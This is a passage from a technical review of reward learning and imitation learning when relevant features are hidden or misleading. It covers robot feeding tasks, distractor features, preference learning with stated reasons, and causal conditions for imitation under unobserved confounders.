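They also tested two remedies, and neither helped. The first penalised the policy for leaving the region covered by the training data, as judged by a pretrained classifier. Performance became worse because the policy could now exploit errors in the classifier too. Laidlaw and colleagues had better results with a similar penalty, so the method of measuring the departure probably matters. The second remedy was to collect fresh preferences on the newest policy's trajectories and retrain, repeating this 50 times. The learned reward still had a low test error, but the policy still performed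 poorly. The paper describes this second trial as a preliminary exploration.

### Hiding the food

The feeding task is also the most direct test of an omitted feature. Its true reward depends on where the food goes, such as how many pieces reach the mouth and how many fall on the floor. Tien and colleagues removed the food from the learner's inputs, but the preferences still depended on it.

| Policy | Average true reward | Success |
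|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, food visible | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned reward, food hidden | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True reward, food hidden | 128.9 | 99.0% |

When the food is hidden, the robot brings the spoon close to the mouth but spills the food. It does well on the visible part of the task because the learned reward still includes the distance between spoon and mouth.

The last row of the table shows that a policy can feed a person without seeing the food, since one trained on the true reward had the same limited view and succeeded almost every time. Its training signal still depended on the food, so it could find a way of moving the spoon that delivered the food reliably. Similarly, if the robot in the park received the true reward after each crossing, it would soon settle on a firm path without any sensor for firmness, because it can tell the 100 paths apart. A robot may therefore need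 a feature to learn the right goal even when it can act well without that feature.

Tien and colleagues measured how much the learned reward changes when each input changes slightly. The reward learned without the food as an input put more weight on a joint angle, two components of the robot's action and one component of the vector from spoon to mouth than the reward learned with it. They describe the joint angle and the action components as irrelevant to the true reward, although their formula for the true reward includes a penalty on the size of the action. They also note that the reward learned with the food as an input weights the spoon-to-mouth vector in a similar way, so hiding the food explains only part of that weight. One would expect these shifts from the omitted-variable formula, but nobody has checked their size against it.

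The reward learned without information about the food was already inaccurate on the training data. Tien and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences of scale and potential shaping. It equals $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of states and actions. Over the training data, the reward learned with the food information was 0.165 from the true reward, a correlation of about 0.95, while the one learned without it was 0.684 away, a correlation of about 0.06. Policy training with the second reward also took the robot much further from the states in the training data, with a divergence of 45.7 against 4.7.

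Other faults gave no such warning. Rewards trained on noisy preferences, or with a larger network, were closer to the true reward than their counterparts on the training data but further from it on the states that the policies went on to reach. The visible inputs evidently could not substitute for the food, which agrees with the park example, where an omission is easiest to detect when the remaining features are poor substitutes. But a designer could not have made this comparison, because EPIC requires the true reward.

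The test covers one task, and its baseline is uncertain. A reward learned with a full view of the feeding task led to 97.3 per cent success in this test but 60.3 per cent in the main experiment, and Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even from 60.3 per cent, a fall to 4 per cent is large.

### Opposite errors

A distractor feature is an observed feature that has no weight in the true reward but correlates with it. The reaching task had eight distractors: the sines and cosines of two joint angles, two angular velocities and the two coordinates of the target. The true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target and on the effort of moving. When Tien and colleagues removed all eight distractors, performance improved drastically, and it declined almost linearly with the number they left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the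 misleading input there was the signed difference, which is part of the true reward.

The reaching task illustrates the risk of including irrelevant features, and the hidden food illustrates the risk of omitting relevant ones. These errors call for opposite corrections and respond differently to data. If the robot in the park has features for both colour and firmness, colour becomes a distractor. With unlimited crossings, the maximum entropy weights are 2 on firmness and 0 on grey. The estimated weight on grey is typically off by about 0.33 after 100 crossings and by about 0.03 after 10,000. Including colour also makes the weight on firmness less certain, raising its typical error after 100 crossings from 0.31 to 0.41.

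A distractor mostly makes the learned weights less precise, whereas more crossings never correct the weight of 1.416 that grey receives when firmness is missing. A distractor is as dangerous as an omission in two situations. The first is when every firm path is grey and every grey path is firm. The learner may then put all the weight on colour, because it cannot tell the two features apart, just as it cannot with the two identical colour readings. The second is when the distractor can take extreme values, which makes a small error in its weight serious, as happened with the spinning arm. With a weight of 0.33 on grey, if a path's camera reading were 10 instead of 1, the robot would value that path at 3.3, more than the 2 it gives to firm ground.

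A designer who knows which inputs matter can fix both errors, but one who has to guess may remove information about the food by deleting an input that looks irrelevant. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features are irrelevant, and they consider it an open problem to learn a reward when some relevant features are unobservable.

### From these tests back to the formula

The experiments differ from the park example in two ways that limit how far its results carry over. First, their rewards are neural networks. A network can respond differently to the same input in different states, and it can combine several inputs into a proxy that no single input provides. The direction given by the formula may still hold, but the size has no direct counterpart in a network.

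The second is that the learner sees preferences instead of demonstrations. The relevant correlation is then the one within the pairs the experimenter shows, not the one among all the available paths. Suppose the experimenter shows the person in the park random pairs of one grey path and one of another colour. She prefers the grey one 80.5 per cent of the time, and a learner with only the colour feature gives grey a weight of 1.416, the same as from her crossings. The two weights agree exactly because the park is symmetric. The weight on grey is 2 if every pair instead consists of a firm grey path and a soft brown one, and 0 if the experimenter makes firmness independent of colour in the pairs. The person's taste is the same each time, so an experimenter can create or remove proxy weight by selecting the pairs.

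Rewards learned from preferences are best known for their use in language models, where a reward model scores the answers. Answer length is a likely proxy because longer answers may also be more thorough. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47 before any correction. *PIKA* (2025) found a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and the model's preferred answer was the longest for 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent by chance. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) comes closer to measuring a weight by regressing each model's choice between two texts on the difference in their length. On a test about utilitarianism, every model favoured the longer text, by 0.07 to 0.14 in log-odds per token (a word or part of one), so ten extra tokens multiply the odds by between 2 and 4. Accuracy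 at equal length was still within 0.03 of the raw accuracy, so length had little effect on which answers the models got right. None of these figures separates a preference for length itself from a preference for qualities that longer answers tend to have.

### Better comparisons and stated reasons

If the experimenter's choice of pairs matters so much, a learner could try to choose them well. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks, each with a misleading cue. In three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves. Still water coincides with success on trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the target has the same position or colour in 90 per cent of training cases,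 but that feature varies freely in testing. For example, most keys that the agent has to fetch are yellow in training.

Chen and colleagues' method repeatedly picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking would most reduce the learner's uncertainty. It asks for a few comparisons to find that place, then derives the preferences between this trajectory and all those already ranked. With the same number of questions, it earned a higher average reward than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks, over five runs each. In a task with water and lava, the averages were 17.7 and 8.7. Ordinary learning varied greatly between runs of that task because some learned to reward the goal and others the still water. The gains were small in two of the tasks, including one where every method did badly. Chen and colleagues report p-values of 0.1 or less and call the evidence not particularly strong.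 They also kept the preferences nearly free of noise.

In these tasks the learner could observe both the goal and the misleading cue, so a well-chosen comparison could distinguish them. A robot that sees only colour could not use the answer to the most informative comparison, between a firm and a soft grey path, because both paths look the same to it.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method in which a person choosing between two trajectories also gives a short reason, such as "because the cube is larger". A pretrained language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the learner represents trajectories. The learner splits each trajectory into a part along this direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference, and in the stricter of two versions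 it also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories to have equal reward.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm has to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. The test swapped these colours. The table gives the share of test pairs after the swap in which the learned reward scored the correct trajectory higher. Before the swap, every method in the table was at least 98 per cent accurate with state measurements and at least 83 per cent accurate with images.

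| Learner | Input | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one task at a time | State | 54.0% | 98.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, four tasks together | State | 70.7% | 100% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| With reasons, four tasks together | State | 77.3% | 100% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Ordinary, one task at a time | Images | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary, four tasks together | Images | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
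| With reasons, four tasks together | Images | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

At 5.3 per cent accuracy, the learner favoured the smaller cube almost every time, much as the colour-only robot does in the reversed park. Training on all four tasks together helped even without reasons, probably because red marked the larger cube in two tasks and the smaller one in the other two. Pooling the original and the reversed park similarly removes the weight on grey. Reasons helped a great deal with image input, where colour is conspicuous. With state measurements they helped less, and they made the result for pulling slightly worse.

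Hwang and colleagues also tested giving reasons for fewer pairs. In a two-task version with state measurements, accuracy on picking after the colour swap was 82.0 per cent when every pair came with a reason, 78.3 per cent when a quarter did, and 54.0 per cent for an ordinary single-task learner with none. With 2,000 preferences per task instead of 1,000, the method with reasons reached 91.3 per cent, while the ordinary learners hardly improved. One would expect this when the training pairs lack the information that separates size from colour.

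A program generated all the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tasks every reason referred to size. Real people would give vaguer and less consistent reasons, which Hwang and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on physical robots. The cubes' size was also always in the input. If the person in the park said "because the ground is firm" to a robot that detects only colour, the same training would make the robot represent colour along the direction for "firm". The proxy weight would remain, but it would look like a weight on firmness. The person's reason would be more useful to the designer, who could read it and add a sensor.

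### New objects and a newly taught feature

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) is the study closest to the park example. It uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from demonstrations, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. A person shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The person cares whether an object is an art supply, but the features include distances to particular objects, so the learned reward favours the paintbrush as a proxy. When the robot later faces modelling clay, the learned reward gives it no useful guidance.

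GIFT keeps the learned weights and changes the description of the new scene. GPT-4o, a language model, first compares the demonstrations with trajectories from an ordinary planner to infer the person's likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". It then classifies each new object by whether it plays the same role as an object from training. For example, it relabels modelling clay as a paintbrush and marks a toothbrush as irrelevant. The robot scores the relabelled scene with the old reward.

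Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward ranked the trajectory the person would prefer above another. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their names, or by asking the language model without first inferring an intent. GIFT did best on all four tasks, beating the next best method by 7 per cent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by 20 per cent on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, where the objects included deliberate decoys. When the task was to store valuables, matching by appearance or name rated a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring and a laptop as dissimilar. In versions of the backpack and drawer tasks on a physical arm, GIFT favoured the modelling clay and a phone over the decoys.

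The language model supplies the missing feature from general knowledge, which works if an object's name is enough to infer the property. Amin and colleagues gave it written descriptions of the objects and caution that descriptions from real sensors may contain errors. GIFT would treat a path described only as "grey" as equivalent to the grey paths from training, whether it was firm or muddy. The inferred intent can also be too broad or too narrow, and GIFT cannot yet withhold an answer when the inference is uncertain.

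Bobu and colleagues had an expert teach a robot arm the one feature it lacked by guiding the arm from positions where the feature was strong to positions where it was weak. In all three tasks, the resulting reward was closer to the true reward than one that a neural network learned from demonstrations with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, regardless of how much data each method received. However, the expert knew from the start which feature was missing.

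## Hidden information and the causal conditions for imitation, 2020 to 2026

A learner may be able to perform as well as the demonstrator even if nobody can name the missing feature. Since 2020, researchers in causal inference have worked out conditions under which this is possible. They start from what the demonstrator knows rather than from a list of reward features, but their description also fits the park. Firmness is a hidden confounder there, a variable that the learner can't see and that affects both the demonstrator's actions and the outcome.

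### The missing tail light

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In the park, arrows run from firmness to the person's choice, from firmness to the reward and from the choice to the reward. The route choice ← firmness → reward is a backdoor path, which connects the choice to the reward without going through any effect of the choice. Holding firmness fixed blocks this path. If two arrowheads on a path meet at a variable, that variable blocks the path by itself, and holding it fixed opens the path.

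Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drones filming cars on a highway. The recordings give the positions and speeds of the demonstrator's car and the car in front, but not the front car's tail light, which the demonstrator watches. In their simplest version, every variable is 0 or 1. $Z$ is the traffic situation visible to the drone, $L$ the tail light, $X$ the decision to accelerate and $Y$ the reward. A fair coin toss decides whether $L$ equals $Z$. The reward is 1 if the driver accelerates when $Z$ and $L$ are equal, or holds back when they differ, and the demonstrator always earns a reward of 1.

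In the recordings, the driver accelerates half the time regardless of $Z$. A learner that copies this earns 0.5 on average, while the demonstrator earns 1. More recordings would not help, and no other rule that uses only $Z$ can earn more than 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues' condition for successful imitation uses a causal diagram with every arrow out of the action deleted, which leaves only the backdoor paths between the action and the reward. The learner can match the demonstrator if and only if some set of variables available to it blocks all of these paths. It then copies how often the demonstrator takes each action for each value of those variables. Matching means that the learner's rewards have the same distribution as the demonstrator's in every model that fits the diagram, even though the learner never observes a reward.

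| Diagram | Backdoor paths from action to reward | Does $Z$ block them all? |
|---|---|---|
| The light affects the action and the reward | $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, $X \leftarrow Z \to L \to Y$, $X \leftarrow L \leftarrow Z \to Y$, $X \leftarrow L \to Y$ | No, the last stays open |
| The light affects only the action | $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, $X \leftarrow L \leftarrow Z \to Y$ | Yes |

In the second diagram, the light still changes what the driver does. But in any given traffic situation, accelerating brings the same reward whether the light is on or off, so a learner that accelerates as often as the driver performs equally well.

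If the condition fails, there is at least one model with that diagram in which no learner can match the demonstrator, but matching may still be possible in a particular model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden variable affects both action and reward, and the demonstrator succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A learner that always takes a particular one of the two actions does equally well. To discover this without seeing rewards, the learner needs a recorded variable through which all of the action's influence on the reward passes.

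Extra inputs can also make imitation fail when the diagram satisfies the condition. Zhang and colleagues tested a modified version of the highway data in which the drone also records the braking of a car on the left. The tail light and the weather both affect that car's braking, and the weather also affects the reward. Because the left car's braking is a common effect of the two, using it as an input opens a path between the tail light and the reward. The total absolute difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's reward distributions was 0.0018 for a learner that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for one that also used the left car's braking. The dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' experiments also made imitation worse, although there the learner could see everything that mattered.

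*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to demonstrators who take several actions in sequence, where a later action can sometimes make up for errors in copying an earlier one. If the second action determines the reward and does not depend on the first, a learner that copies only the second action properly does no harm. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 10,000 random models for each of four causal diagrams. In the diagram where only the second action could make up for the first, the average gap from the demonstrator's performance was 0.04 per cent for the causal method and at least 0.26 per cent for two standard ways of choosing inputs. For another diagram, the causal method identified imitation as impossible, while the standard methods returned biased policies without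 warning.

### A correct reward and a wrong forecast

Bareinboim and colleagues also applied the driving example to inverse reinforcement learning. The data include $Y$, a yes-or-no measure of the distance to the front car, and the true reward is $\alpha Y$ with an unknown positive $\alpha$. In the version without hidden information, $Y$ is 1 whenever the driver accelerates, and the driver mistakenly holds back one time in ten. The driver and a learner that copies the driver both earn $0.9\alpha$. A learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning always accelerates, because accelerating always produces $Y = 1$, and earns $\alpha$.

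Suppose that the front car slows down half the time. $Y$ is 1 if the driver accelerates when the front car keeps its speed, or holds back when it slows down. The driver sees the tail light and always chooses correctly, so $Y$ is 1 in every recording, whether the driver accelerates or holds back. A learner that reads the effects of actions directly from these recordings estimates that every policy earns $\alpha$, but always accelerating earns $0.5\alpha$.

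The learner has put a positive weight on the right feature, so its reward is correct. But it wrongly expects accelerating to work as well for it as it did for the driver, who chose the right moments to accelerate. The loss can be larger than in the published example. If the front car slowed down nine times in ten, always holding back would earn $0.9\alpha$ and always accelerating $0.1\alpha$, but estimates from the recordings would still give both a value of $\alpha$. The robot in the park makes the opposite mistake, since it knows exactly which colour it will walk on but misjudges what that colour is worth.

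The remedy combines the graphical condition with reward learning. Ruan and co-authors introduced the combination in *Causal imitation learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), and Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of it. The learner first looks for inputs that satisfy the condition, then drops any that it can spare. With this smallest set, the diagram and the recordings together determine the feature expectations of every policy that uses those inputs, including policies that the demonstrator never followed. The learner then solves

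$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\big(E_D[\phi_i] - E_\pi[\phi_i]\big)$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is the same game that Syed and Schapire used, with a causal calculation of $E_\pi[\phi_i]$ in place of the ordinary one. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, Ruan's learner can search more widely, over all policies whose effects the diagram and the data determine.

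Dropping the spare inputs matters because a reward learner has to predict what would happen under other policies, whereas an imitator only has to reproduce what happened. Bareinboim and colleagues give a two-step example in which an input is harmless for imitation but makes those predictions impossible.

If the true reward is among the candidates, the solution performs at least as well as the demonstrator, and better if some policy beats the demonstrator under every candidate reward. In Bareinboim and colleagues' simulation, the causal reward learner outperformed the demonstrator, causal copying matched it, and the ordinary versions of both did worse than the demonstrator. This is one simulated model, and its description is puzzling. The learner is told that the reward rises with two of its five inputs, but the stated reward is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, so raising any one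 input can lower the reward.

The method allows hidden variables to influence the demonstrator's actions and the recorded features, but it assumes that the reward depends only on recorded variables. This assumption fails in the park, where a learner with only the colour feature would still always take a grey path, as with Syed and Schapire's original method. Benac and colleagues' smallest-adjustment method at least measures how much the recorded variables leave unexplained.

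### Hidden variables that occur more or less often later

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner whose recorded demonstrations omit a variable the demonstrator acted on, perhaps for privacy reasons. This variable, called the context, stays the same throughout an episode and may affect both the reward and how states change. Once deployed, the learner can see the context and try out policies, but it receives no reward.

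In one version of the park example, the grey paths are clay, which is firm when dry and soft when wet, and the others are sand, which is soft when dry and firm when wet. The person always takes a firm path. The record shows only the colour of each path taken, but the robot has a rain sensor. If half the days are dry, the person takes grey paths half the time. The robot can match this by taking grey paths on dry days and sand on wet ones, which always keeps it on firm ground, or by doing the reverse, which always puts it on soft ground. The record is equally consistent with both.

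Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. Every deterministic policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal for some reward, and the data cannot rule any of them out. They suggest drawing one of these policies at random for each episode. In the park, this gives firm ground half the time.

If 80 per cent of days are dry, both when the person is recorded and when the robot is deployed, the ambiguity disappears, because only the correct policy takes grey paths 80 per cent of the time, as the person does. But if the robot doesn't know how often it rained during the demonstrations, the wrong policy fits again, since 80 per cent of those days might have been wet. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that two policies consistent with the recordings always exist if the context does not affect how states change and there are at least as many contexts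 as actions. Each policy can be the worst possible one under the reward that makes the other optimal.

Imitation works much better if the context affects only how states change and not the reward. Any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies in the deployment environment is then optimal, even if contexts occur with different frequencies there, as long as each of them also occurred in the demonstrations. Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that crosses four rooms to reach a goal. The recordings omitted the positions of the walls, and changing how often each wall layout occurred made little difference to the agent's success.

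In intermediate cases, if a reward that omits the context is never wrong by more than $m$, the loss is at most $2m$. In the clay and sand park, $m$ is 1, so the bound is 2, the same uninformative limit that Abbeel and Ng's residual gives for a single crossing.

A designer might instead assume that the context frequencies have not changed much. If the odds of each context differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ between demonstrations and deployment, the recorded frequencies differ by at most $\Gamma - 1$ from those the demonstrator would produce in deployment. This bound is useful when $\Gamma$ is close to 1, but at $\Gamma = 2$ it equals 1, and no two frequencies can differ by more than that.

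In an experiment with a simulated recommender system, the demonstrator saw 20 features of each user and chose 10 documents to show. The learner had 100 recorded trajectories without the user features. It reached the optimal score when the mix of users in deployment matched the mix in the recordings, and its score fell as the two mixes diverged. When the deployment mix was the mirror image of the recorded one, the learner adopted a catastrophic policy but still estimated its performance as near the optimum. Tennenholtz and colleagues caution that neither the matching mix nor the mirrored one is necessarily realistic. When the learner also received rewards in deployment, the recordings became useful again, and the learner could reweight them to fit the new mix.

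### Noise that nobody sees

Something that neither the demonstrator nor the learner observes can also affect the demonstrator's actions. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish this from information hidden only from the learner, using the example of airline tickets. Staff set profit margins knowing about seasonal demand and coming events, which the dataset omits. Operating costs also affect the final price, but staff do not know them when they set the margin. A learner should try to infer the influence of demand and events from other evidence and remove the influence of operating costs.

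Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the intended action:

$$a_t = \pi_D(s_t, o_t) + n_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action at time $t$, $s_t$ is the recorded state, $o_t$ is what only the demonstrator sees, and $n_t$ is the noise. Ordinary copying fails because of omitted-variable bias. The noise also influences the states, so a regression of actions on states that omits the noise attributes some of the noise's effect on the actions to the states.

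They also assume that noise values at least $k$ steps apart are independent. The history up to $k$ steps ago then helps to predict the current state but is unrelated to the current noise. Econometricians call such a variable an instrument and use it to recover an effect despite a hidden confounder. The learner looks for a policy $\pi_L$ that takes the whole history $h_t$ as input and satisfies

$$E\big[a_t - \pi_L(h_t)\,\big|\,h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

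The algorithm first learns to simulate the last $k$ steps from the older history, then fits the policy to the simulated histories, in which the noise and the state are no longer linked. Using the whole history also lets the policy partly infer $o_t$. For example, a run of high prices suggests a busy season.

The shortfall in total reward over $T$ steps is at most

$$T^2\,(c\,e\,\nu + 2d)$$

where $e$ is the remaining training error, $\nu$ grows as the instrument weakens, $c$ depends on the distribution of the noise, and $d$ measures how far the history falls short of revealing what the demonstrator saw. More data can reduce $e$ but not $d$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 500 steps, as in their experiments, the term with $d$ alone exceeds the largest possible loss once $d$ is above 0.001. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter but would rarely guarantee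 good performance in practice.

The tests covered the ticket example and three simulated walking and running robots, whose target speed only the demonstrator knew. Each learner had 40 trajectories of 500 steps. In the ticket example, ordinary copying scored close to a random policy, with or without the history as input. A method that removed the noise but ignored the demonstrator's private information did better, and Shao and colleagues' method did best. Its advantage over the method that only removed noise shrank as $k$ grew, and at $k = 20$ in the ticket example the two were about level. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the value of $k$ generally cannot be confirmed from data, and that their method does not suit fields such as healthcare, where the noise typically does not simply add to the action.

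### Imitation without the right weights

Shao and colleagues learn a policy but no reward, so their guarantee does not describe any weights. Zhang and colleagues' condition does not describe weights either. In one version of the park, it holds even though the weight on grey is entirely proxy weight.

The person in the earlier example considers one path at a time, gaining 1 for accepting a firm path and losing 1 for accepting a soft one. When they can see firmness, they gain 0.34 on average per path considered. A robot that copies their acceptance rates for each colour gains 0.22, because firmness affects both the person's choice and the reward, which leaves a backdoor path open between the two.

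Now suppose the person can't judge firmness in advance either, but knows what share of paths of each colour is firm. Accepting a grey path is worth 0.8 on average, and accepting any other is worth −0.8. With the same random variation as before, the person accepts 79 per cent of grey paths and 21 per cent of the others. Firmness no longer affects the choice, and colour blocks the only remaining backdoor path, so Zhang and colleagues' condition holds. A robot that copies these rates gains as much as the person, 0.23 per path.

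A probit fitted to the same choices gives grey a weight of 1.6. This is exactly $v\delta$, without the usual shrinkage, because the part of firmness that colour cannot predict does not affect the person's choices. The true weight on grey is still zero. In the reversed park, a robot with this reward loses 0.23 per path, while a person who had learned the new meaning of the colours would gain 0.23.

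The same diagram describes both parks because its arrows show which variables influence which others, but not how strongly or whether the effect is positive or negative. The condition guarantees that a learner can match the demonstrator in each park from demonstrations given there, but not that a policy or reward learned in one park will work in the other.

Even in the original example, where the person sees firmness, a robot could copy the person perfectly if the record identified each of the 100 paths. But neither its weight of 1.416 on grey nor its knowledge of the person's favourite paths would help it in a park with different paths.

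All of these conditions also depend on a diagram that somebody has to supply. In the driving example, the diagram that permits imitation and the one that forbids it differ only in the arrow from the tail light to the reward. The drone records neither variable, so its recordings would be the same with or without the arrow, and someone who knows about driving has to decide whether to include it.

According to Shao and colleagues, Ruan and co-authors showed in *Causal imitation for Markov decision processes* (2024) that exact imitation under hidden confounding is impossible without additional assumptions, and developed cautious algorithms for cases where the data only narrow down the possible answers.

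A designer who has never thought of firmness will leave it out of the causal diagram. Colour will then seem to block every backdoor path, and the robot will wrongly pass the condition even though it gains 0.22 where the person gains 0.34. Adding crossings from the reversed park could reveal the error.
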